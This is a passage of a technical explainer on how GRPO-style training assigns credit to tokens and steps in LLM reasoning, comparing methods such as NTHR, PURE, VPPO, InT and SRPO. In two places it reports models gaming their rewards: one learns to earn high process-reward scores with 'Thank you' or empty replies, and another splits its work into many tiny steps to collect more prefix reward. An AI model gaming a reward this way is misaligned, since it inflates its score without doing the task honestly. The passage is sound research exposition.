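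This is the earlier push, scaled by the dot product of the two hidden vectors. The more similar the model's representations of the two contexts, the more of the push carries over. Suppose a second context has the same three probabilities and receives 80% of the push. The penalised token's probability then falls from 0.70 to 0.616 there, compared with 0.594 in the context where the penalty was given.

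Even correctly flagging a token as an error can make the same token less likely where it is right. "10% of £8 is £0.08" is false, but "1% of £8 is £0.08" is true, and the two contexts differ by one digit. Unless the model represents them very differently, penalising "£0.08" in the first also makes it less likely in the second. Wrongly flagging "four" in "twelve pens make four groups" could likewise make the model less likely to say that twelve eggs fill four boxes of three.

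The formula covers only the last layer. Ren and Sutherland's general version replaces the dot product with a matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one context affects another through all the weights. In their example, training a network to recognise a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4. In their DPO experiments, paraphrases of rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, though the model had been trained on neither.

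### When right answers lose out

A failed rollout and a successful one for the same question often share most of their reasoning, so penalties on the first should reach the second. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this for GRPO. They used two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on a standard set of competition-style problems called MATH, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder competition questions from AIME. The model answered each question eight times, and they kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question separately, they restored the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the $N^+$ right answers:

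$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\left[\ln \pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\theta}(y_i^+ \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update. The update rewarded these answers, so they should have become clearly more likely. For many questions their probability barely rose, and with the DeepSeek model a large share became less likely.

To test whether the penalties were responsible, Deng and colleagues repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. The right answers then gained far more, several times as much on many of the questions where they had gained least. On the Qwen mathematics model, though, the right answers to some questions gained more with the penalties.

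They call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a question $x$ and a right answer $y^+$ when

$$\ln \pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+\mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{init}}(y^+\mid x) + \epsilon$$

where the two policies are the model before and after training, and $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the right answer has to become less likely. With a positive $\epsilon$, a rise that is too small also counts, so the definition includes cases milder than the name suggests. The name goes back to preference training, where Razin and colleagues had described likelihood displacement in 2024: DPO could make preferred answers less likely along with the rejected ones. Their remedy was to discard the training examples that caused it. Deng and colleagues object that this wastes data and misses the cases where a right answer rises too little.

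Their theorem identifies what makes the rise small. Let $q$ be the share of right answers in the group. For a right answer $i$, the rise gets smaller as this quantity grows:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\sum_{k}\sum_{j,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,(h^+_{i,k}\cdot h^-_{j,k'})\;-\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1-q}{q}}\sum_{k}\sum_{i',k''}\alpha^+_{k,k''}\,(h^+_{i,k}\cdot h^+_{i',k''})$$

The first part adds up the overlap between every token of the right answer and every token of the wrong answers. The second part does the same, but with the right answers in place of the wrong ones. Two tokens overlap when their hidden vectors point the same way and their prediction errors are similar. The prediction error is the vector $\mathbf{1}[i=k]-p_i$ from the softmax update, and $\alpha$ is the dot product of two such errors. The square roots are the sizes of the GRPO advantages, which in the pen example were 1.73 for the wrong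 answers and 0.58 for the right ones.

The proof treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and assumes that all answers to a question start with different tokens. The second assumption fails in one of Deng and colleagues' examples, where the right and wrong answers both begin with "To determine", though they call it mild. The quantity still predicted better than chance which questions' right answers would gain least. The researchers ranked 57 AIME questions by it and compared the top ten with the ten whose right answers had gained least. Half matched, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking. For 47 MATH questions, 60% matched, compared with 21.3%.

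Most of the wrong answers behind the smallest gains were nearly right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. The failed answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The tokens with the most overlap were words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all used in sound reasoning. Another failed answer was correct but in the wrong format. A third reached the right number several times but kept checking until it hit the length limit.

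### Sparing the tokens that right answers share

Deng and colleagues propose a method called negative token hidden reward (NTHR), which weakens the penalty on those tokens. It scores each token of a wrong answer by its total overlap with the right answers in the group. To set a threshold, it computes how much each right answer's tokens overlap with the right answers on average, and takes the lowest of these averages. It then multiplies the penalty on wrong-answer tokens that score above the threshold by $2\,|q-0.5|$.

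In the pen example, $q$ is 0.75 and the factor is 0.5, so a spared token would receive −0.87 instead of −1.73. If half the answers were right, the factor would be zero and the spared tokens would receive no penalty. The calculation reuses hidden vectors that training computes anyway. On the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it took 22 of the 522 seconds in each training step.

In the single-update test, with the factor set to zero throughout, right answers gained more than under plain GRPO on all the questions. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the choice of tokens mattered. Full training runs gave these average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

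| Model | Before training | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training questions | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, short answers only | 37.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

NTHR has a higher average than GRPO in every row, but the averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. The 3-billion-parameter model shows the largest gain, 2.4 points. Its score on AMC, a set of competition questions, rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the set has 40 questions and that the model got five more right. On the other four benchmarks together, NTHR did very slightly worse than GRPO. The choice of multiplying factor matters about as much as the choice of method. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,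 using $q$ as the factor gave 40.6%, below plain GRPO, and using $1-q$ gave 42.7%. The evidence that NTHR protects right answers within one update is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% when trained on rewards alone, with no penalties, which was 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. Weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong answers gave 40.0%, also below GRPO. Both gaps are small, but they suggest that the model learns something useful from the penalties, and that the ones worth weakening are those on tokens that also appear in right answers.

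NTHR identifies tokens that would be harmful to penalise, whether or not they are errors. These can include a false token if it resembles one in a right answer. Its score could also be used to check a detector's flags, by sparing any flagged token that overlaps heavily with successful rollouts. Deng and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Penalties and rewards that cancel

The overlap between right and wrong answers can also be useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured every token's probability before and after a GRPO update on Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly half of the tokens' probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage. The shares of tokens that became more likely and less likely were similar in successful and failed rollouts. Most of this effect disappeared when they trained on successful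 rollouts alone, so it must come from the interaction between successful and failed rollouts.

Their explanation uses the same two dot products as Deng and colleagues' theorem. To a first approximation, the change in a token's log-probability is the sum of a push from its own advantage and a push from every other token in the batch, each weighted by the overlap. When both positions contain the same token, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the prediction errors contribute

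$$(1-p)(1-p')$$

How much two identical tokens affect each other depends on the product of one minus each token's probability. This is 0.25 for two tokens at 0.50 and 0.0025 for two at 0.95. Different tokens usually contribute very little, so tokens affect each other mainly when they are identical and the model was unsure of both. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update. Removing the identical, low-confidence ones lowered the probability of the token under study in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

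In GRPO, the advantages of a group sum to zero, so a token that appears equally often in good and bad rollouts gets rewards and penalties that roughly cancel. A token more typical of the good rollouts keeps a net reward. Cheng and colleagues call this the cancellation hypothesis. It would explain how a model can learn which tokens matter from a single score for the whole answer.

Two findings support this. Training on successful rollouts alone mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, which good and bad answers share, whereas full GRPO shifted the reinforcement towards words used in the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also sampled continuations to estimate how much individual tokens improved the chance of success. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely scored higher on this estimate than those it had made less likely, in both failed and successful rollouts.

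Deng and colleagues' displacement and Cheng and colleagues' cancellation are largely the same arithmetic. If penalties on "prime" in a failed answer offset the rewards for "prime" in a successful one, the successful answer as a whole gains less probability, which is laziness by Deng and colleagues' definition. But this may do no harm, because the model would already write "prime", and the remaining reward falls on the tokens that set the successful answer apart. The offset becomes harmful when it leaves a sound token with a net penalty. This would fit Deng and colleagues' results, where removing all the penalties lowered accuracy and softening selected ones seemed to help.

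The balance also depends on how developers build their batches. Many training systems split the rollouts for one question across several updates, so penalties arrive without the rewards that would offset them. Cheng and colleagues kept the rollouts for each question together and waited for enough rewarded and penalised ones before each update. This raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%, though the gain is inflated because the ordinary run had become unstable. The average rose from 31.9% to 36.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

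### Tokens at the start and end of an answer

Rewards and penalties may not cancel even on words that open every rollout, because some versions of GRPO divide each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose the six right answers to the pen question have 400 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 200 each. The rewards on a shared opening then sum to 6 × 0.58 / 400, or about 0.009, and the penalties to 2 × 1.73 / 200, or about 0.017. The opening gets a net penalty even though three quarters of the answers that used it were right.

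*GTPO* (Simoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) uses token position to decide which penalties to remove. It defines a conflict token as one that appears at the same position, counted from the start or the end, in at least one rollout with a positive advantage and one with a negative advantage. For the unbroken runs of conflict tokens at the beginning and end of each answer, it sets the penalties to zero and doubles the rewards. It leaves penalties and rewards in the middle of the answer unchanged, because the same word there can mean different things in different rollouts.

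The rule mainly protects formatting, such as the tags that mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. It would protect steps 1 and 2 of the pen solution only if the successful rollouts used the same words in the same places. It can also protect mistakes. If one lucky success shares a faulty opening with seven failed rollouts, that opening gets only rewards.

Simoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school word problems with this correction alone. It beat GRPO on accuracy and formatting for the first 2,500 steps, then declined and eventually fell below it. The full method, which also discards rollouts where the model was very unsure of its tokens, stayed ahead of GRPO, so the treatment of conflict tokens can't explain the long-run advantage by itself. Part of their argument for the correction also looks mistaken. They state that GRPO sharply penalises tokens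 that the model is almost certain of, but the softmax formula and their own general version of it both show that the push on such a token is close to zero.

### What a sparse penalty gives up

The following is an inference, because none of these experiments used a pure error-token penalty. Suppose a detector wrongly flags "four" in step 1 of run A, and all eight rollouts open with the same words. Under GRPO, the rewards and penalties on that shared opening would cancel. Under a pure error-token penalty with $\lambda = 1.73$, the flagged token gets −1.73 and nothing offsets it. The penalty also spreads to similar contexts, where no rewards offset it either.

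The closest evidence comes from a test in which Cheng and colleagues put successful and failed rollouts into separate updates, so that rewards and penalties could no longer cancel within an update. Performance dropped substantially. But those updates still penalised every token of every failed answer. An error-token penalty applies to far fewer tokens, so there is less for rewards to cancel, and a perfect detector would never penalise sound tokens directly. How much the missing rewards matter depends on how many tokens are wrongly flagged and on how much even correctly placed penalties affect other tokens.

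Keeping the ordinary rewards for successful rollouts would restore much of the protection. In the example, "four" would receive six rewards of 0.58 and one penalty of 1.73, a net push of +1.73. This works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right, because otherwise there are no rewards to offset a misplaced penalty.

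## Penalties on sound steps before the error

Training can penalise the sound steps before an error even when a detector flags the right step. This depends on whether the developers choose which tokens to update or only which step gets the reward. A pure error-token penalty updates only the flagged tokens. Many training programs instead take a reward for each step and calculate the advantages themselves. At step 3 of run A, the model calculates 10% of £8 as £0.08. If a developer enters a reward of −1 for that step, such a program may well lower the probability of steps 1 and 2 too.

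### From rewards to advantages

Reinforcement learning usually judges a step by everything that follows it. The return of step $t$ adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the answer:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), steps 1, 2 and 3 all have a return of −1, because the penalty comes at or after each of them. Step 4 has a return of 0 because it comes after the penalty. To avoid penalising steps 1 and 2, the developer has to mask the update by setting their advantages to zero after the program calculates the returns.

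Here is run A under four schemes. The uniform penalty is GRPO's without dividing by the standard deviation, and it assumes the group's mean reward is 0.8. The changes in success probability are the illustrative ones used earlier.

| Step of run A | Uniform penalty | Summed return | Change in success probability | Masked penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four groups | −0.8 | −1 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 2. £8 | −0.8 | −1 | +0.05 | 0 |
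| 3. 10% of £8 is £0.08 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.60 | −1 |
| 4. £8 − £0.08 = £7.92 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

The four changes in success probability add up to −0.8, so the uniform penalty applies the loss of the whole run to every step. The summed return also penalises the sound steps, 1 and 2, as heavily as the error, even though the detector made no mistake.

Summing makes sense because an early step can make a later error more likely. Over many rollouts, the summed return discourages whatever tends to come before penalties, which lowers the expected number of penalties. A masked penalty only makes the model less likely to write £0.08 once it reaches that point, however it got there. It gives the same values as a return with $\gamma = 0$.

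When $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the further a step is before the error, the less it is penalised. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns in run A are −0.81, −0.9, −1 and 0. Step 2 gets a larger penalty than step 1 only because it is closer to the error. Discounting also shrinks the reward that early steps receive for a right answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step 50 steps before the end would receive about half a per cent of it.

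An accurate baseline works better. Suppose the £0.08 is the model's only mistake on this question and appears in 20% of answers. The expected return is −0.2 at every point before step 3 and 0 afterwards. Subtracting it leaves −0.8 on each of the first three steps of run A, so this one rollout still makes steps 1 and 2 less likely. But the same two steps get +0.2 in the 80% of answers without the mistake, so their average across all answers is zero.

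To spare the sound steps in every single rollout, training has to use the baseline at both ends of a step. If $V_t$ is the expected return just before step $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Steps 1 and 2 now get 0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0, step 3 gets −1 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.8, and step 4 gets 0. The same formula gives the column of changes in success probability when a reward for a right answer replaces the penalty. As before, the difficulty is getting a good estimate of $V_t$ at every step. A baseline fixed for the whole question, as in GRPO, would leave −0.8 on steps 1 and 2 and give step 4 an advantage of +0.2 because it comes after the mistake.

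### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the step-by-step rewards but replace the sum. Their method, PURE, takes scores from a process reward model and gives each step the lowest score still to come, up to the worst step $w$:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

With a single −1 at step 3, this min-form return and the summed return both give run A −1, −1, −1, 0. They differ when several steps have scores, especially when some scores are positive.

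One of PURE's training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number, has three planning steps and then six solution steps, with the first error at step 5. Under the summed return, the planning steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the sound step 4 gets −0.17 and the error gets −1.07. A model trained on these values would learn to plan without solving anything. PURE, which uses a smoothed version of the minimum, gives all nine steps negative values, from −0.14 at step 1 to −0.32 at step 5, then back towards zero, ending at −0.05.

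PURE deliberately penalises the sound steps before the worst one. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue that these steps form the context that led the model to write the worst step. They add that an outcome reward would also have made every step of the failed answer less likely.

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with the summed return collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 it averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. With PURE it reached 49.3%, or 53.3% when a tenth of the questions also had an answer to check. An outcome reward alone gave 48.3%. Most of the lead at 53.3% comes from AMC23, a small competition set. On the other four benchmarks, both versions of PURE and the outcome reward average between 45.3% and 46.0%. PURE learned faster, matching the outcome reward's accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% as many training steps.

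A method can penalise sound early steps and still train well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues credit PURE's stability partly to the limited range of its return, which is the minimum of the step scores and so stays within their range, whereas a sum can grow with every extra step. But PURE only delayed the exploitation of the reward model. When trained on process scores alone, the model eventually learned to earn high scores with replies such as "Thank you" or with empty replies.

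The choice of baseline also changed how the model wrote. One version used the other answers' average score per step as the baseline, subtracted it at every step, and then summed the results. An answer with more steps had more subtracted from it, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead avoided this.

### Rewarding the good prefix

In VPPO, Liu and colleagues put a positive reward at the end of the good prefix, and the return carries this reward back to every earlier token.

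The argument for VPPO starts from the 3,000 failed rollouts mentioned earlier, in which the good prefix averaged 34% of the steps. The rollouts came from Qwen3-4B-Base, and a process reward model located the first errors. Liu and colleagues compared 300 of these locations with those given by OpenAI's o1. The locations matched in 60.3% of cases, and the process reward model's was earlier in 25.0% and later in 9.3%. If o1's locations were correct, the good prefixes averaged somewhat more than 34% of the steps.

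The researchers then used the 30 questions of AIME25, a mathematics competition, to test whether these prefixes were useful. The partly trained model wrote 32 complete answers to each question. The researchers cut each wrong answer just before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. On eight questions, all 32 original answers had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On one question, at least one original answer had succeeded but every continuation failed.

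This shows that a failed answer can contain the beginning of a right one, but not that the prefix helped, because some of the eight questions may have needed only more attempts. A question with 32 failed answers could get up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 fresh attempts. If the model solves a question once in 100 tries, 32 fresh attempts will all fail about 72% of the time, but 1,024 will almost certainly include a success.

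In training, VPPO gives each token a value $R_{i,t}$. This is 1 for every token of a right answer, $\alpha$ for tokens in the rewarded prefix of a wrong answer, and 0 for the remaining tokens of a wrong answer. The advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \bar{R}_j$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $\bar{R}_j$ is the average value over the tokens of rollout $j$. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it can become extremely small and inflate the advantages.

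The formula does not always reward the prefix. Suppose the model answers the pen question eight times, and the rewarded prefix makes up half of each wrong answer:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of right answers | Advantage of the prefix in wrong answers | Advantage of the rest of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| 1 | +0.66 | +0.16 | −0.34 |
| 0 | none to reward | +0.25 | −0.25 |

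When most answers to a question are right, VPPO still penalises the good prefix of a wrong answer, though less than the rest of that answer. It rewards the prefix when the group's average falls below $\alpha$, as it does on hard questions. Unlike GRPO, VPPO also produces an update when all eight answers are wrong. For a model already tuned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues set any negative advantage on the prefix to zero.

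VPPO scored higher than GRPO on all three models they tested. These are average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The fairest comparison is with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, since VPPO also drops that step. In this comparison, the treatment of the prefix accounts for 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain comes from a single competition, on which VPPO scored 12.9% and GRPO scored 6.7%.

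The advantage was often larger when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts per question on two AIME competitions, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of questions when trained with VPPO and 53.3% with GRPO. The gains were 3.5 points for the smaller base model and 2.5 for the instruction-tuned one. This would fit the explanation by Liu and colleagues, who expect outcome rewards to concentrate the model on the few routes that happened to succeed, whereas not penalising the beginning of a failed attempt keeps its route available.

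The detector finds the exact first error in only 63.2% of wrong solutions on ProcessBench. In another 25.0% it flags an error too early, in 7.3% too late, and in 4.5% it flags none. Liu and colleagues regard only the late flags as harmful, because those reward false steps. But an early flag gives the sound steps between the flag and the real error the same advantage as the error. VPPO then treats those steps much as GRPO would, so it loses the benefit of not penalising them.

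### Smaller steps for a larger reward

VPPO prompts the model to number its steps and identifies them by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole good prefix, the model began to split its work into many tiny steps. It used 26 numbered steps on one short problem about combining two functions, while the model trained with their corrected version used four, plus a line for the final answer.

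They call this step inflation, and it follows from how the penalty works. Suppose step 3 of run A had read "The discount is 10%, and 10% of £8 is £0.08". The detector would reject the whole step, including the true first half. If the model instead put "The discount is 10%" in its own step, that half would join the good prefix and earn $\alpha$. The model can therefore increase its reward without making fewer mistakes.

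To fix this, they reward a shortened prefix that leaves out the last few tokens before the first error. Any part of a faulty step that the model splits off then mostly falls in the unrewarded section. They tested three ways to choose how much to cut on Qwen3-4B-Base. Cutting as many tokens as the question contains gave an average of 35.4%, cutting 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and cutting a tenth of the answer's length gave 34.5%. Rewarding the whole prefix gave 34.4%.

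The best version of VPPO shortens the prefix, and the tokens it cuts get the same advantage as the error, so it penalises correct text just before the mistake. In a short answer such as run A, the cut could remove the whole good prefix. The one-point gain suggests that this did less harm than the inflated steps, at least in these experiments. Both VPPO and the discarded baseline in PURE gave the model a reason to change its step boundaries, but in opposite directions. A masked penalty gives no reward for the prefix, so splitting a step would earn no extra reward, but it would still protect the correct half from the penalty.

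### True steps that lead to failure

Sparing every true step assumes that true steps are also useful. Suppose the model starts the pen question by working out that one pen costs about £0.67, which is true to the nearest penny. Twelve pens then cost about £8.04, and with 10% off the answer is £7.24, which is 4p too high. A detector that looks for false steps might flag the £8.04 or nothing at all, but either way it spares the rounding that caused the error.

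If the rounding lowered the success probability from 0.80 to 0.30, an advantage based on that change would be −0.50. The summed return would also discourage early rounding over many rollouts if the detector flags something later in such answers, because those answers would receive more penalties than others. A masked penalty would never discourage early rounding directly, and VPPO could even reward it on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

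The same applies to larger choices, such as attempting a proof by checking cases when there are too many. Every case may be correct, and the answer can still run out of space. Penalising the last thing the model wrote won't make it choose a better method. But penalising a sound step that the model can't yet follow up, like the equation it couldn't solve, would steer it away from a good method.

Some results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the prefix can be protected too much. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 reduced the average for Qwen3-4B-Base to 33.0%, below GRPO, while values from 0.3 to 0.7 all gave about 35.4%. In the group with one right answer out of eight, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 would give the prefix of a wrong answer +0.38 and the right answer only +0.48, so the model would gain little from finishing correctly. The floor that prevents penalties on the prefix also lowered the averages of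 the two base models by 0.7 and 0.8 points, but raised the instruction-tuned model's average by 0.8. Liu and colleagues think the instruction-tuned model writes better prefixes, which deserve more protection.

They also prove that rewarding the prefix can greatly speed up learning, but their proof doesn't address this dispute. It considers a problem with $H$ steps, two options at each step and only one sequence that leads to the right answer. With an outcome reward, the model learns nothing until it happens to produce the entire sequence, which takes about a million attempts on average if there are 20 steps. With a reward for the good prefix, it can learn one step at a time, and the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to $H$. In this setting the good prefix is by definition the part that can still lead to the right answer, so there can't be a step that is true but can't lead to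 the right answer.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, made a more direct comparison. They took 334 hard competition problems on which a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times, and measured how many it could solve from different starting points with 32 attempts each:

| Starting point | Problems solved out of 334 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 |
| The correct steps before the first error | 31 |
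| The same steps plus the original error | 29 |
| The same steps plus a corrected step | 80 |

On these problems, the model did no better starting from a correct prefix than starting from scratch. The difference between 40 and 31 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the prefixes did harm. The reported success rates are too low to be consistent with the first three counts at 32 attempts per problem, which makes the levels less reliable than the comparison. Removing the error let the model solve only two more problems. Some of the prefixes may have followed a poor approach. Others may have been sound but stopped just before a step the model couldn't find, and the rise to 80 with a corrected step suggests that this was common.

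### Replacing the first wrong step

The corrected steps come from intervention training (InT), a method from Yang and colleagues. The model compares its failed answer with a reference solution section by section, finds the first error, and writes a single step to replace it. In run A, the replacement would be "10% of £8 is £0.80". The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer. They then have the model write 32 continuations from the prefix and the new step, and keep the example if at least one is right. Of 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 passed this test.

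The model next learns to imitate the prefix together with the replacement, then goes through ordinary GRPO. The imitation stage has no penalties, and makes the faulty step less likely only by making its replacement more likely. Most replacements are under 200 tokens, while a full answer averages almost 7,000, so the model wrote nearly all the text in a complete corrected answer.

Yang and colleagues used 235 problems to test which parts of the answer the model should imitate. After training on the prefix and the replacement, the model solved 202 of them. Without the prefix it solved 162, and when they added the successful continuation it solved 111. They expected the prefix to matter because without it the model might begin differently and make another mistake that the replacement wouldn't fix. They attribute the poor result with the continuation to the model having fewer ways of finishing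 left to explore.

This is better evidence for keeping the prefix than the comparison of starting points, but it concerns prefixes that come with a correction and have led to at least one right answer. That filter removes many of the steps that are true but don't help reach the answer. It doesn't guarantee a good route, because a prefix passes if only one of its 32 continuations succeeds.

On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, the untrained model scored 11.7%, the model trained with GRPO alone scored 23.5%, and the model trained with InT and then GRPO scored 25.6%. Yang and colleagues report overall averages of 33.7% with InT and 28.3% with GRPO alone, but these include the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages are 34.9% and 32.0%, a gain of about 3 points. Imitating the complete reference solutions before GRPO, which replaces the model's own sound steps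 with someone else's, did much worse than leaving those steps in place. It lowered the test average to 21.2%, below the untrained model's 25.1%.

InT depends heavily on the reference solutions. The model solved 47 of the 334 hard problems when it had to correct its answers without them, compared with 80 when it had them. InT also can't correct a strategy that contains no false step, because it looks for the first error and keeps everything before it.

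### Starting again from an earlier point

Another option is to return to a point in the failed answer and let the model try again from there. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing the point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to identify its first error without a reference solution, then resets to just before that error.

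For each question, the model writes four fresh answers and four continuations from the reset point. Training compares the four continuations only with one another and masks the shared prefix. In run A, a correct reset would return to the end of step 2. If three continuations then calculate the discount correctly and one writes £0.08 again, the three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73. Steps 1 and 2 get no update from this group. All four continuations start from the same text, so any difference in outcome must come from what the model wrote afterwards. This method also rewards £0.80 in the same context, whereas penalising only the error tokens would not.

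Samanta and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Every method used eight rollouts per question. SRPO scored best on seven of the ten benchmarks with the larger model and on six with the smaller one. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, so returning to an earlier point seems to help mainly when the model chooses the point.

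The gains were uneven. On problems like those in training, the larger model scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. On physics questions, which it had not trained on, it scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, but the SRPO score varied by about 12 points between runs. Better credit for individual mathematical steps doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The results on programming problems are clearer. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and made the same progress two to three times as fast, though training and testing used the same problems with different checks.

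The model often misjudged where it had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of SRPO's resets in the programming tests came too late and left the error in the prefix. With four continuations, the model found at least one right answer from 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of those that still contained the error. Unlike a late flag in VPPO, a late reset doesn't reward the false step, because SRPO masks the prefix. But the model then uses its attempts trying to recover from a mistake it could have avoided.

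The theory behind SRPO defines a good reset point by expected reward, not truth. A point is improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward at least a set amount above what the model usually achieves from there. If one point in ten is improvable, resetting only to those points requires a hundredth of the samples for an update and guarantees five times the improvement. These are mathematical bounds for one idealised update, and they assume that something reliably identifies the improvable points.

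By this definition, the right reset point for the rounded pen price is before "One pen costs about £0.67", where a better step is available. SRPO would probably reset later, because it prompts the model to find the first error, and the rounded price isn't an error. The four continuations would all start from the rounded price, and masking would exempt it from any penalty. Training on the fresh answers can still discourage the rounding, because it compares whole answers and gives a net penalty to an early choice that usually fails. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the fresh answers with continuations from a second reset point, the smaller model did worse on most of the benchmarks.

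## Penalties on correct content after the error

Many schemes, such as VPPO and the method of Han and colleagues, treat everything after the first error as wrong. In run B, they would penalise the correction in step 5 as heavily as the mistake in step 3.

### Why later steps count as wrong

Later steps rely on the false premise. Step 4 subtracts correctly but reaches the false conclusion that the pens cost £7.92. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the correctness of such a step ill-defined. The first error is also the easiest to label consistently. Two people marking run A could agree that step 3 is the first false step and still disagree about step 4, because one judges the subtraction and the other the result. When Jia and colleagues train a detector on the human labels in PRM800K, they mark every step from the first error onwards as wrong.

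For their own method, they label prefixes instead of steps. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

Error monotonicity means that a prefix containing an error stays faulty however it continues. The case for it is strongest in proofs. A derivation that rests on a false line doesn't establish its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true, and adding more lines can't change that.

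Monotonicity also lets developers train a detector for individual steps using only final answers, because a wrong answer must have at least one faulty prefix. Jia and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and reached an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods that also need no human step labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9.

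But the label describes the argument so far, not the latest step. In run B the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the only change is at step 3. A penalty on every step labelled 1 would fall on steps 3 to 6, which monotonicity does not justify. A penalty on the change alone would fall only on step 3 and miss the second error, in step 6.

The property also depends on the model never retracting a claim. Jia and colleagues restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction and sketch, but did not test, an extension for the rest. They represent the reasoning as a graph of claims, with an arrow from each claim to whatever the model derives from it. Retracting a claim deletes part of the graph. Step 5 of run B would delete the £0.08 and the £7.92, leaving an argument with no error. A detector that scores the current graph could then credit step 5 for the improvement and flag step 6 for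 the new mistake.

### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label the steps after an error according to what each one does about it. Error propagation means that a step builds on the error without correcting it or trying a new approach, and they label it incorrect. Error cessation means that a step corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach, and they label it correct. For run B, the different rules give:

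| Step of run B | Does the answer so far contain an error? | Does the current argument contain an error? | Label under propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four groups | No | No | Correct |
| 2. £8 | No | No | Correct |
| 3. 10% of £8 is £0.08 | Yes | Yes | Incorrect |
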